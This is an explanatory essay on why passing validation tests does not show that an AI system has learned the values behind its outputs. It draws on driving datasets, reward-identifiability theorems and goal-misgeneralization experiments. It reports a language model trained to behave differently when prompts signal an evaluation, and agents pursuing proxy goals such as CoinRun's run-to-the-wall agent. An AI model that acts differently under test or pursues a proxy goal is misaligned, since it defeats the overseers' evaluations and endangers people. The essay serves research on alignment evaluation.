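# Why passing a validation test may not show that an AI system has learned the values behind its outputs

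## What a validation test measures, and what lies behind the outputs

Many AI systems learn by example. Engineers record what people do, train a program to produce the same actions in the same circumstances, and then run a validation test, which checks the trained program on examples from the same source that they kept out of training. Engineers often keep two such batches, a "validation set" to consult during development and a "test set" for the end, and a check on either one counts as a validation test.

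A good score shows that the system's outputs resemble what people did. Developers would often like to conclude that the system has also learned what those people were trying to achieve or protect. Automated driving is a convenient example for examining this inference, because the actions are simple and nearly everyone agrees on at least one thing a driver should protect.

Two automated cars might both stop for every pedestrian in the held-out recordings, one because it brakes for upright shapes at marked crossings and the other because it brakes to avoid harming people. Every pedestrian in the recordings happens to be upright and on a marked crossing, so both cars get a perfect score. But if a man slips on a real road and lies in the lane far from any crossing, only the car that brakes to avoid harm will stop. An upright shape at a crossing is a proxy, a feature that coincides with the intended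 one in the training data but may not elsewhere. The fallen man is a separating case, a situation in which two explanations of a system's past behaviour predict different actions.

### From driving logs to a score

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published a dataset that shows how recorded driving can be turned into a test. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, cut real driving logs into 4,021 segments of 20 seconds and assigned 2,037 of them to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to testing. Each segment pairs the information available to the driver (video from eight cameras, the vehicle's speed and recent path, and a coarse route command such as "go left") with the path the vehicle then took. In the test segments, the video stops after 12 seconds and Waymo withholds the remaining eight. The system being tested must propose a path, which is usually scored by its average distance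 from the recorded one. Some of the logs record Waymo's own software driving, so the reference driver is not always a person.

The simplest way to learn from such logs is behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of human experts. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to turn observations into actions. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to turn the pixels from one front camera directly into a steering command. The only training signal was the human steering angle, which did not include the driver's reasons for turning the wheel. A decade later, *DriveZero* (2026) still describes imitation of human driving logs as the way most end-to-end systems learn, where an end-to-end system is a single learned system that handles everything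 from sensors to motion.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), for example, describes a policy trained to imitate an expert, in this case the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the software stored an observation *o* (the last five frames of camera and laser data, plus speed and lane position) and the expert's action *a* (throttle, brake, steering). Training adjusted the policy π to minimize the average of ℓ(π(*o*), *a*), where ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the policy's action and the expert's. Kieto trained on 165,777 of these five-frame windows and held back 71,108. The validation score is the same average over the held-back windows.

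That average can hide poor braking. In Kieto's data, 89% of the windows show straight driving and only 2% show any braking, so a policy that never braked would agree with the expert about braking 98% of the time. Between the end of the first pass through the training data and the end of the tenth, the total validation loss fell to about an eighth of its value, while the average brake error nearly doubled, from 0.009 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The early figure comes from a single evaluation and may be noise, but anyone watching only the total would have seen steady improvement. Kieto calls low validation loss "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of driving ability, and saying that a system can drive well claims less than saying that it has the right values.

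Companies with vehicles on public roads do more than clone human driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training by reward and penalty in simulation, a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it, and a shift from manual driving data to the fleet's own autonomous mileage. At Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, the software learns a reward function, a numerical score for possible paths. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that engineers fit that score so that recorded human driving comes out as the most probable choice, then write rules by hand for rare events such as wrong-way traffic, where expert demonstrations may be missing or wrong. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, even classes plain copying of the expert as "misalignment" because it optimises an incomplete objective.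 The two cars are therefore a simplification, but the difficulty they illustrate remains with these methods, since a reward function fitted to human driving can depend on upright shapes at crossings just as a cloned action can.

### How far a perfect score reaches

Under the right conditions, developers can use a validation score to predict how closely the car will match the human record on the road, without knowing anything about how the car works inside. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines the score as the average error on the test items and gives three conditions for it to estimate the expected error, which is the average over the whole population from which the items came. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on it. The items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.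 For the score to predict performance on the road, that distribution must also be the one the car will meet in use.

When a system passes every case in a test, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high its failure rate could still be. If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the fact that a system that fails with probability *p* passes all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting operations with no complications, provided *n* is above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate when *n* is large.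 A system that passes 10,000 cases without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 0.03%, or one case in 3,300.

Now suppose that the two cars act differently in 1 situation in 100,000. The probability that a test of 10,000 independent cases contains no such situation, and so cannot distinguish the cars, is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. With 100,000 cases, the chance of missing every difference is still 37%, and it takes about 300,000 to reduce it to 5%. Even a test that large would contain only three such situations on average. Three errors would lower a score by a thousandth of a percentage point, so someone would have to examine the individual failures to notice the difference.

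Even a rare difference can matter when a system is used at large scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the fleet drives millions of miles a week and encounters one-in-a-million events weekly. If a fleet encounters a million situations a week, a difference that appears in one of every 100,000 situations would come up about ten times a week.

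These calculations all assume that cases are independent, which is seldom true of driving data. Kieto's 71,108 validation windows come from 448 recordings, most of them about 30 seconds long, and neighbouring windows share four of their five frames. If the policy had made no errors, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.004% counting windows, or 0.7% counting recordings. The right *n* is between 448 and 71,108, probably much nearer 448. Kieto also took the validation windows from the same drives as the training windows, so uses them only to diagnose the fit, not as evidence of driving ability.

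The nuScenes dataset, a widely used collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, has a similar overlap. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of its validation samples lie within five metres of a training sample. When the researchers divided this and a second dataset by geography instead, some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision on a 100-point scale. The task was to map the surrounding road, so the drop need not be the same size for braking, but a braking test could well reward memory of a place in the same way.

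A larger sample doesn't help when the source contains no separating cases. If nobody in the recordings ever lies in the road, then *p* is zero for that source, and the chance of missing the separating case is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, even when *n* is a billion. Kieto's policy drove for hours in the simulator without a collision, but there were no other vehicles or people on the road. Either of the imaginary cars could have done the same without revealing what it brakes for.

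Ordinary driving logs come fairly close to this condition. Xu and colleagues searched some 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual and difficult scenes. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers then rejected most of those, leaving about 0.03%. If we treat the share of miles as a share of cases, a car that failed in every one of these scenes would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing 10,000 randomly drawn cases without a fault. Xu and colleagues responded by building their dataset from the rare scenes. This helps detect any difference that shows up in those scenes, but some ambiguity about values would remain even with unlimited data.

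The difference between the two cars matters only when they are used in situations the test didn't cover. If both cars stop for everyone they will ever meet, a pedestrian has no reason to care which is which. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that any conclusion stronger than the expected error needs further assumptions, stated and defended separately. The conclusion "this car brakes to protect people" needs the assumption that no rival rule would have earned the same score, but the shape-braking car follows such a rule.

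### Output, intention and value in one recorded stop

Suppose a driver stops at a crossing for a woman with a pushchair. The log records the output as camera frames, a brake value, and a speed that falls to zero. The driver intended to let the woman cross, and the reason may have been a wish not to hurt anyone, respect for the law, courtesy, or fear of a fine. Any of these reasons would have produced the same log.

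The philosopher Iason Gabriel has sorted out what an AI system might align with in such a case. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates, and the stop at the crossing can serve to tell them apart:

- **Instructions:** what someone told the system to do. "To the station, fast" would, if taken literally, count against stopping.
- **Expressed intentions:** what the person meant, including the unspoken condition that nobody gets run over on the way.
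- **Revealed preferences:** what behaviour shows. At this crossing, the driver chose waiting over going.
- **Informed preferences:** what the driver would have wanted if rational and fully informed, for instance about the cyclist close behind.
- **Interests:** what is objectively good for the person.
- **Values:** what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Behaviour cloning works from revealed preferences. Gabriel points out that these give reliable information only about choices people face in real life, which makes it hard to model preferences for situations that observers rarely see, such as emergencies like the man lying in the lane. People also choose badly. If the recorded drivers creep over stop lines, a cloned car that does the same gets full marks on the validation test.

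Written rules do not fully capture the values behind them either. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had spent a day a week at Waymo for six years, noted that crossing double lines in the road is illegal in California, but that people sometimes want a self-driving car to cross them. A driver who knows what the lines are for can usually recognise those times.

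The word "value" needs defining. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's account of values, roughly facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, too vague to work with, and instead proposes "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". This definition fits the two cars well. A careful driver attends to the painted stripes because people cross there, so the stripes are instrumental to protecting people, who matter to the driver for their own sake. The shape-braking car responds to the stripes and the shape for no further reason.

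On this view, choices are still evidence about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all three but are not the proper target. The same caution applies outside driving. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link that doesn't benefit them, and that the click may not reflect what they value.

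### Fitting, representing and being governed by a value

"The system has learned the value" can mean at least three things. A system *fits* a value when its outputs match those of people who hold it. It *represents* the value when it contains information about the value. It is *governed by* the value when that information determines what the system does, including in new situations.

Both cars' behavior on the held-out recordings fits the value of not harming people, but only the harm-avoiding car is governed by that value. A third car could fall between them. Its network accurately estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person nearby and uses the estimate to predict where people will walk, but its brake still responds to upright shapes at crossings. An engineer who found the estimate inside the network might be wrongly reassured.

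Dragan described a version of this gap in language models in a talk. Ten years earlier, she said, she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it did not know that anyone cared about it. A current model such as Google's Gemini does have that knowledge. She now worries that developers have no way to extract it and make it what the system optimises. She also described a model that was given a plan to make people merely think they were happy. The model rejected the plan when the prompt asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but accepted it when the prompt asked for only a yes or no. This is a single anecdote, but if we take it at face value, the relevant consideration was available to the model, and the wording of the prompt determined whether it affected the answer.

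*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a more technical account of how a goal could govern behaviour. Under its definition, a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model of how the world will change and another of how much reward each state brings. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and uses the scores to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned to pick out real outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single network without such separate parts does something equivalent. Being governed by a value is also somewhat broader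 than planning towards a goal, because information about people's safety could control the brake directly, without any planning.

Philosophers disagree over whether *understanding* a value takes more than having it govern what one does, perhaps concern for the people involved or the capacity to experience anything at all. A car might stop for the fallen man and every other person in its way, yet have neither. Experiments, crash records and studies of networks' internals are mainly evidence about whether a value governs what a system does, so we can weigh them without taking a side in that dispute.

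## Theory: why one record of behaviour fits many sets of values

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is standing close to the kerb, that braking would delay a driver by 2 seconds, and that driving on carries a 1% chance of hitting the person. If the driver regards a collision as being as bad as *w* seconds of delay, the expected harm of driving on is equivalent to 0.01 × *w* seconds. If the driver brakes, we can infer only that 0.01 × *w* is more than 2, so *w* is above 200. Weights of 300 and 1,000,000 both fit, but a driver with the first weight would run the same 1% risk to save four seconds, while a driver with the second would rather wait two and a half hours.

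Recording this scene a billion times would not distinguish the two drivers, because both brake every time. This problem is separate from a shortage of test cases, which more data can fix. Different scenes can narrow the range of possible weights. For example, at a risk of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 2,000 seconds and only the driver with the higher weight still brakes. But each scene gives only an upper or lower bound on a driver's weight, and the bounds are correct only if the driver weighs risk against delay without error.

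### From behaviour back to rewards

The problem matters in practice because some engineers, such as those at Aurora, try to recover the weights from recorded driving. Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is at least as good as any other, and found a great many. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. If neither delay nor collisions count, braking is as good as any other action.

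Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it is an added assumption and can easily mislead. In the braking scene, the margin is 0.01 × *w* − 2, which grows with *w*. Engineers who used only this rule would choose the largest weight they allow, whatever weight the driver really applies.

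Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what a learner still cannot determine about the driver's rewards when it has unlimited data and knows how the driver's choices depend on those rewards. This is a question of identifiability, which means whether any amount of a given kind of data could single out one explanation. If the driver always takes the best action, the data cannot rule out any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best, such as the change from 300 to 1,000,000. The data barely constrain the rewards in situations that the driver never reaches, such as meeting the man lying in the lane.

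A driver who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their values than one who never does. Under a common model called Boltzmann rationality, people choose the better option more reliably when it is better by a larger margin. In the braking scene, the probability of braking is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the number of seconds by which braking is better on average and β measures how consistently the driver picks the better option. If β is 1, a driver with a weight of 300 brakes about 73% of the time, while a driver with a weight of 1,000,000 practically always brakes, so an observer with unlimited recordings could tell them apart. But the observer would need to know β, because a driver with a weight of 210 and a β of 10 also brakes 73% of the time in this scene. The formula also gives a wrong weight if the driver's lapses come from tiredness and are unrelated to how close the options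 are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change to the reward function leave behaviour unchanged, even when the Boltzmann model is exactly right and β is known. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* with R + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Here Φ is any score assigned to situations, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trip, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. A reward function that appears to reward being near schools can therefore produce exactly the same driving as one that ignores schools.

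The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same, and it can turn a value upside down. Here are two invented reward functions for the braking scene, in seconds:

| | Ordinary driver | Perverse driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −2 | −2 |
| Drive on, nobody hurt | 0 | −6.06 |
| Drive on, person hit | −300 | +300 |
| Average for driving on at 1% risk | −3 | −3 |
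| Average for driving on at 2% risk | −6 | +0.06 |

When the risk of a collision is 1%, both drivers judge braking to be better than driving on by the equivalent of one second, so they brake equally often and make mistakes at the same rate. Yet the perverse driver counts a collision as a gain. If a wetter road raises the risk to 2%, the ordinary driver has more reason to brake, but the perverse driver has reason to drive on.

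### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity would harm nobody if the risk stayed at 1%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the data come from a Boltzmann-rational person and conditions do not change, every reward function that fits the data ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. They call this good news, with the caveat that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. The wrong reward function can be good enough for an engineer who only wants a car to copy good driving on the same streets, but not for one who wants to know what the driver was protecting.

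The guarantee no longer holds once conditions change. Skalse and colleagues consider a learner that cannot tell from its data how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, like anyone watching the two drivers in the table. If the probabilities of those outcomes change, then for any choice of average rewards for the affected actions, some reward function fits all the old data perfectly and yields those averages under the new conditions. Skalse and Abate add that such a misleading alternative exists for every true reward function, however small the change. They prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

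This result assumes that the reward can depend on what follows an action, as well as on the situation and the action. Skalse and Abate point out that excluding such reward functions can reduce the problem in some cases. This limits the theorem, though a penalty for hitting someone is most naturally a penalty on what follows the action. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that the data do not rule out the perverse reward function, but gives no reason to expect a learner to arrive at it.

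Developers can also ask people which stretches of behaviour are better. In principle, these comparisons can reveal much more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that if people's choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly, unlimited comparisons of every possible fragment of behaviour determine the reward of every event that could happen. Such comparisons would expose the perverse driver, since a judge with those values would usually prefer the clip in which the car hits someone. If people compare only whole trips from the usual starting points, their choices can't rule out some potential shaping, and they don't constrain the rewards of events that no such trip could include.

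Here too, error-free answers are less informative than noisy ones, because they give only an order. Suppose the only possible trips are one with no delay, one with a 2-second delay and one with a collision, and people always rank them in that order. Any *w* above 2 would produce this ranking, so an engineer still could not tell whether *w* is above 200, which determines whether to brake at a 1% risk of collision. Noisy answers avoid this problem because the error rate indicates how far apart two options are, but only if the errors have the form that the engineer assumes.

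### When people make mistakes

A driver slows to walking pace at a stop sign, sees an empty junction and rolls through. The driver may think that saving three seconds is worth a tiny risk and breaking the law, or may believe in stopping fully but have slipped into a bad habit. An engineer who wants a car to share the driver's values needs to know which explanation is right before deciding whether the car should roll through too.

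Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner stands for all the person's skill, bias and carelessness, and it turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes (p, R) compatible with π. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

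That planner is silly, but another incompatible-looking pair is harder to dismiss. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. A rational driver with reward R therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational driver with reward −R, who wants collisions and fines but always picks the worst action for getting them. Either driver could have produced the rolling stop. If an engineer chose −R by mistake and gave it to a competent planner, the car would seek collisions.

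The two braking weights give different predictions at a risk of 0.1%, so a well-chosen scene can distinguish them, but no scene can distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both pairs produce the same policy everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, so more observation wouldn't help. They also use an existing proof about corrupted reward signals to show how badly a learner could do without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

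Asking the driver whether the rolling stop was a mistake may not settle the question, because the answer might depend on who had talked to the driver beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about risky choices. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

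### Testing the finished system

A developer who tests a finished car has the same problem with the car in the driver's place, since the developer sees what the car does and wants to know what governs it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint about language models, states this as a theorem. The set Θ contains hypotheses about the system, each of which specifies how the system would respond in every possible interaction. Under hypothesis θ, the system takes action *a* with probability π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), where *h* is the interaction so far and *z* is anything the system can observe that is correlated with being in a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

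1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. Θ includes hypotheses under which the system's behaviour may depend on *z*.
3. Θ includes two different hypotheses under which the system behaves identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can tell the two hypotheses apart. In the proof, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of any recorded interaction as a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's responses. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible test result has the same probability under both, and no scoring rule can do better than chance at telling them apart.

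The third assumption comes close to restating the conclusion, which follows almost entirely from it. The second assumption makes the third more plausible but is not needed in the proof. The shape-braking car and the harm-avoiding car satisfy the third assumption even though neither responds to any sign of a test. In a toy example in the same preprint, an agent has to get past lava. Guardrails line the bridge in every tested layout, but only half the time in use. Santos-Grueiro compares an agent that avoids lava with or without guardrails, one that steers by the guardrails and fails without them, and one that takes a shortcut through the lava when guardrails are sparse. All three would get through the tests safely.

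How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how likely training is to produce such pairs. With a finite test and a flexible enough model, a pair will nearly always exist in theory, but that doesn't make it a likely result of training. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and notes that it applies where nothing else, such as a bias in the learning method, fixes behaviour outside the test. The preprint also describes a small language model deliberately trained to behave differently when a prompt signals an evaluation, which shows that such a system can be built but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Santos-Grueiro's modest practical conclusion, which seems right, is that passing a test places a system among those that comply under the tested conditions, and some of those may behave badly under other conditions.

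Philosophers have long known the general form of this problem. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two statements make different predictions about emeralds not examined by then. Goodman's answer was that people rely on "green" because they have long used it to predict successfully, which is a fact about people and their language rather than about the emeralds.

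Saul Kripke found a related puzzle in Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asking what the person would answer for a larger sum does not help, because people sometimes get sums wrong, and nobody can call an answer wrong without already knowing which rule the person meant to follow. The engineer at the stop sign has the same problem. Grue is about predicting the next case, so more cases eventually settle it, but Kripke's puzzle, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, would remain even if someone had predicted every case correctly.

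### Whether training favours the intended explanation

Most people never think about grue, and they learn addition rather than quaddition. Similarly, engineers do not train a car by drawing at random from all the rules that fit the record. Every learning method has inductive biases, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines as the properties that determine which of the available models the method returns. A method that favours simple rules may well produce "avoid hitting people" rather than "brake at 1% risk but not at 2%". On this view, the theorems only list explanations that no sensible learning method would return. This objection is serious, and the proofs about demonstrations and testing do not refute it.

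Whether a system learns the intended rule depends on whether training favours that rule over others that fit the same data. Cars usually appear in cities and birds in natural surroundings, so an image classifier can label many photographs correctly from the background alone. The right bias depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that a bias towards shape would be right for recognising birds, but one towards colour or texture might be better for recognising traffic signs or marking up medical scans. In driving, "upright shape at a marked crossing" may be easier for a network to compute from pixels than an estimate of who might get hurt. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the shape rule, which is only a proxy for avoiding harm.

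Developers cannot tell from a validation score which model the bias has favoured. Teney and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean that many models score equally well on data from the training source but differ in other ways, such as how well they perform elsewhere. They conclude that developers need something else to choose among these models, such as a validation set from different conditions or an expert's knowledge of the task, and that larger datasets and networks alone will not provide it. Their claim about larger datasets is convincing when the added data is of the same kind. It is weaker when the data comes from varied sources, since it may include cases where the models behave differently, and Teney and colleagues accept that such data can help.

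Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does little to identify a person's values. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. A program that outputs the simplest pair compatible with a person's policy can be extended to apply the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy. A few more lines then produce a second pair, consisting of a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This second pair explains nothing, because it amounts to the claim that the person wants to do exactly what they do. But its program is only a few lines longer than the one for the simplest pair, so a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it. Simplicity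 also gives almost no reason to choose (p, R) over (−p, −R), since switching between them takes only two changes of sign.

The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character to write, so Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which these basic operations are short. They also conjecture that the pair most people would endorse is considerably *more* complex than the empty ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main argument for this is that a realistic account of human error needs an enormous amount of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have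 to include such facts.

This reply is sound, but it answers a narrower question than the objection raises. The pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann compare all give the same policy in every situation, including the one with the man lying in the lane. They show that even if we fully know a person's policy, we cannot use simplicity to work out what the person really wants. This does not establish that training will produce the shape-braking car rather than the harm-avoiding one, because those two cars follow different policies, and one may well be simpler. The result matters most to a developer who wants a car to do better than its teachers by keeping their values without repeating their lapses, because that developer has to decide what counts as a lapse.

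Skalse and Abate later treated inductive bias more generally, as a rule that picks one reward function for each possible set of data. They prove that when the data are too ambiguous for an application, no such rule can fix the problem. The two drivers in the table show why. At a risk of 1% they leave identical records, so a learner must return the same reward function for both. If the car will then drive where the risk is 2%, the ordinary driver's values call for braking and the perverse driver's values call for driving on, so any reward function the learner returns will be wrong about one of them.

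But the proof requires the learner to be right about every conceivable driver, and a learner biased to always assume an ordinary driver would be right about almost every real one. Skalse and Abate also discuss restricting both the true and learned reward functions to a smaller set, which may reduce the ambiguity and eliminates it if the set contains only one function. Someone has to choose the set, though, and they cannot confirm from the data that they chose correctly.

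Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar position by considering how people judge each other's motives and mistakes. These judgements often agree. Observation and a preference for simple explanations cannot produce this agreement, so people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that building a few of them into a learning system would let it infer the rest from data. Progress appears to have been difficult. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases and their rewards in separate steps and ran into significant practical problems.

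A driver rolls through a stop sign, notices a child and brakes hard with a look of horror. A passenger will conclude that rolling through the sign was a lapse and that the braking showed what the driver cares about, because the passenger has spent a lifetime among people who react in the same way. A network trained only on camera images and steering angles may or may not have biases that lead to the same conclusion, and finding out requires experiments on trained systems.

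## Experiments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

To find out which rule training tends to produce, researchers train a system in a setting where the intended goal and a proxy always require the same actions, and check that it does well on new examples of the same kind. Then they change the setting so that the goal and the proxy require different actions. In the example of the two cars that stop at crossings, the change would be to put the fallen man in the road.

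The system has to score well first, because a badly trained system would fail the last test anyway. How it fails also matters. A car that swerves at random near the fallen man has lost its driving skill, whereas one that drives smoothly on towards him still has that skill but is guided by something other than his safety.

### Imitators that mistake an effect for a cause

The best-known driving example is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which a camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this footage could learn to brake when the light is on. This rule would be wrong only at the moment when braking begins, so it would score very well on held-out recordings. On the road, the car would never start to brake, because the light comes on only once the car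 is braking. If engineers covered the dashboard, the same network would have to learn when to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on simple control tasks and Atari games. Both networks in a pair learned from the same demonstrations, but one could also see the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they had to act for themselves, those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had both the lower validation loss and the lower game score, so anyone choosing by validation loss would have picked the worse player.

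Something similar had already happened in simulated driving, where nobody had planted a misleading signal. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game GTA V and gave only one of them the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove little more than half as far as the other and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though the margins of error on that figure are wide. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result matches the symptom they describe, but it doesn't show which feature the network relied on.

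*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) identified a common form of the problem. A network that sees the last few moments can often infer the expert's previous action, and repeating that action is nearly always right. Suppose an expert driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. At 20 recorded actions a second, that makes 1,200 actions, and a policy that repeats the expert's previous action gets 1,199 of them right. It misses only the switch from brake to throttle, so on a real road it would never start moving when the light turned green.

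To test whether trained networks do this, Wen and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on six simulated robots, then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted each action. The imitators were more predictable than the experts on all six robots, and on the humanoid their prediction error was about 38 times smaller. The more an imitator's predictability exceeded its expert's, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot kept its knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over, while some running robots never moved.

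These imitators lacked skill, and it would be a stretch to say that they pursued a rival goal. A car that never leaves a green light, for example, has not learned how to drive. The experiments show that a model can score well on validation while relying on the wrong feature, and that this reliance can even raise its score. As a possible repair, De Haan and colleagues trained a policy for each possible set of causes, found the situations in which those policies disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. This is a search for separating cases, and it needed far fewer questions than a standard method that keeps asking the expert about whatever the imitator encounters.

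### Agents that keep their skill

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced the more worrying kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, a network that learned by trial and error, received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so memorising them was of little use, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

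The trained agent reliably reached the end of these levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The reward was what the researchers intended, so the failure did not come from a mistake in the reward. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

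The researchers described the agent as running to the right, but other descriptions, such as "run to the wall", also fit its behavior. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies, so describing the agent as having a single goal is a simplification.

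Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell whether a failing agent is using its skills to pursue the wrong goal or has lost those skills. For a path τ, they compare p_agt(τ), the probability that something pursuing one of many possible goals would take it, with p_dev(τ), the probability that some fixed, goalless rule would produce it. They count the failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is larger on average. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had only memorised a route had a probability of 0.07. These probabilities quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so the judgement would be informal for a real car.

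*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed. Another team had trained an agent in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a set order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It lost points throughout, and its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

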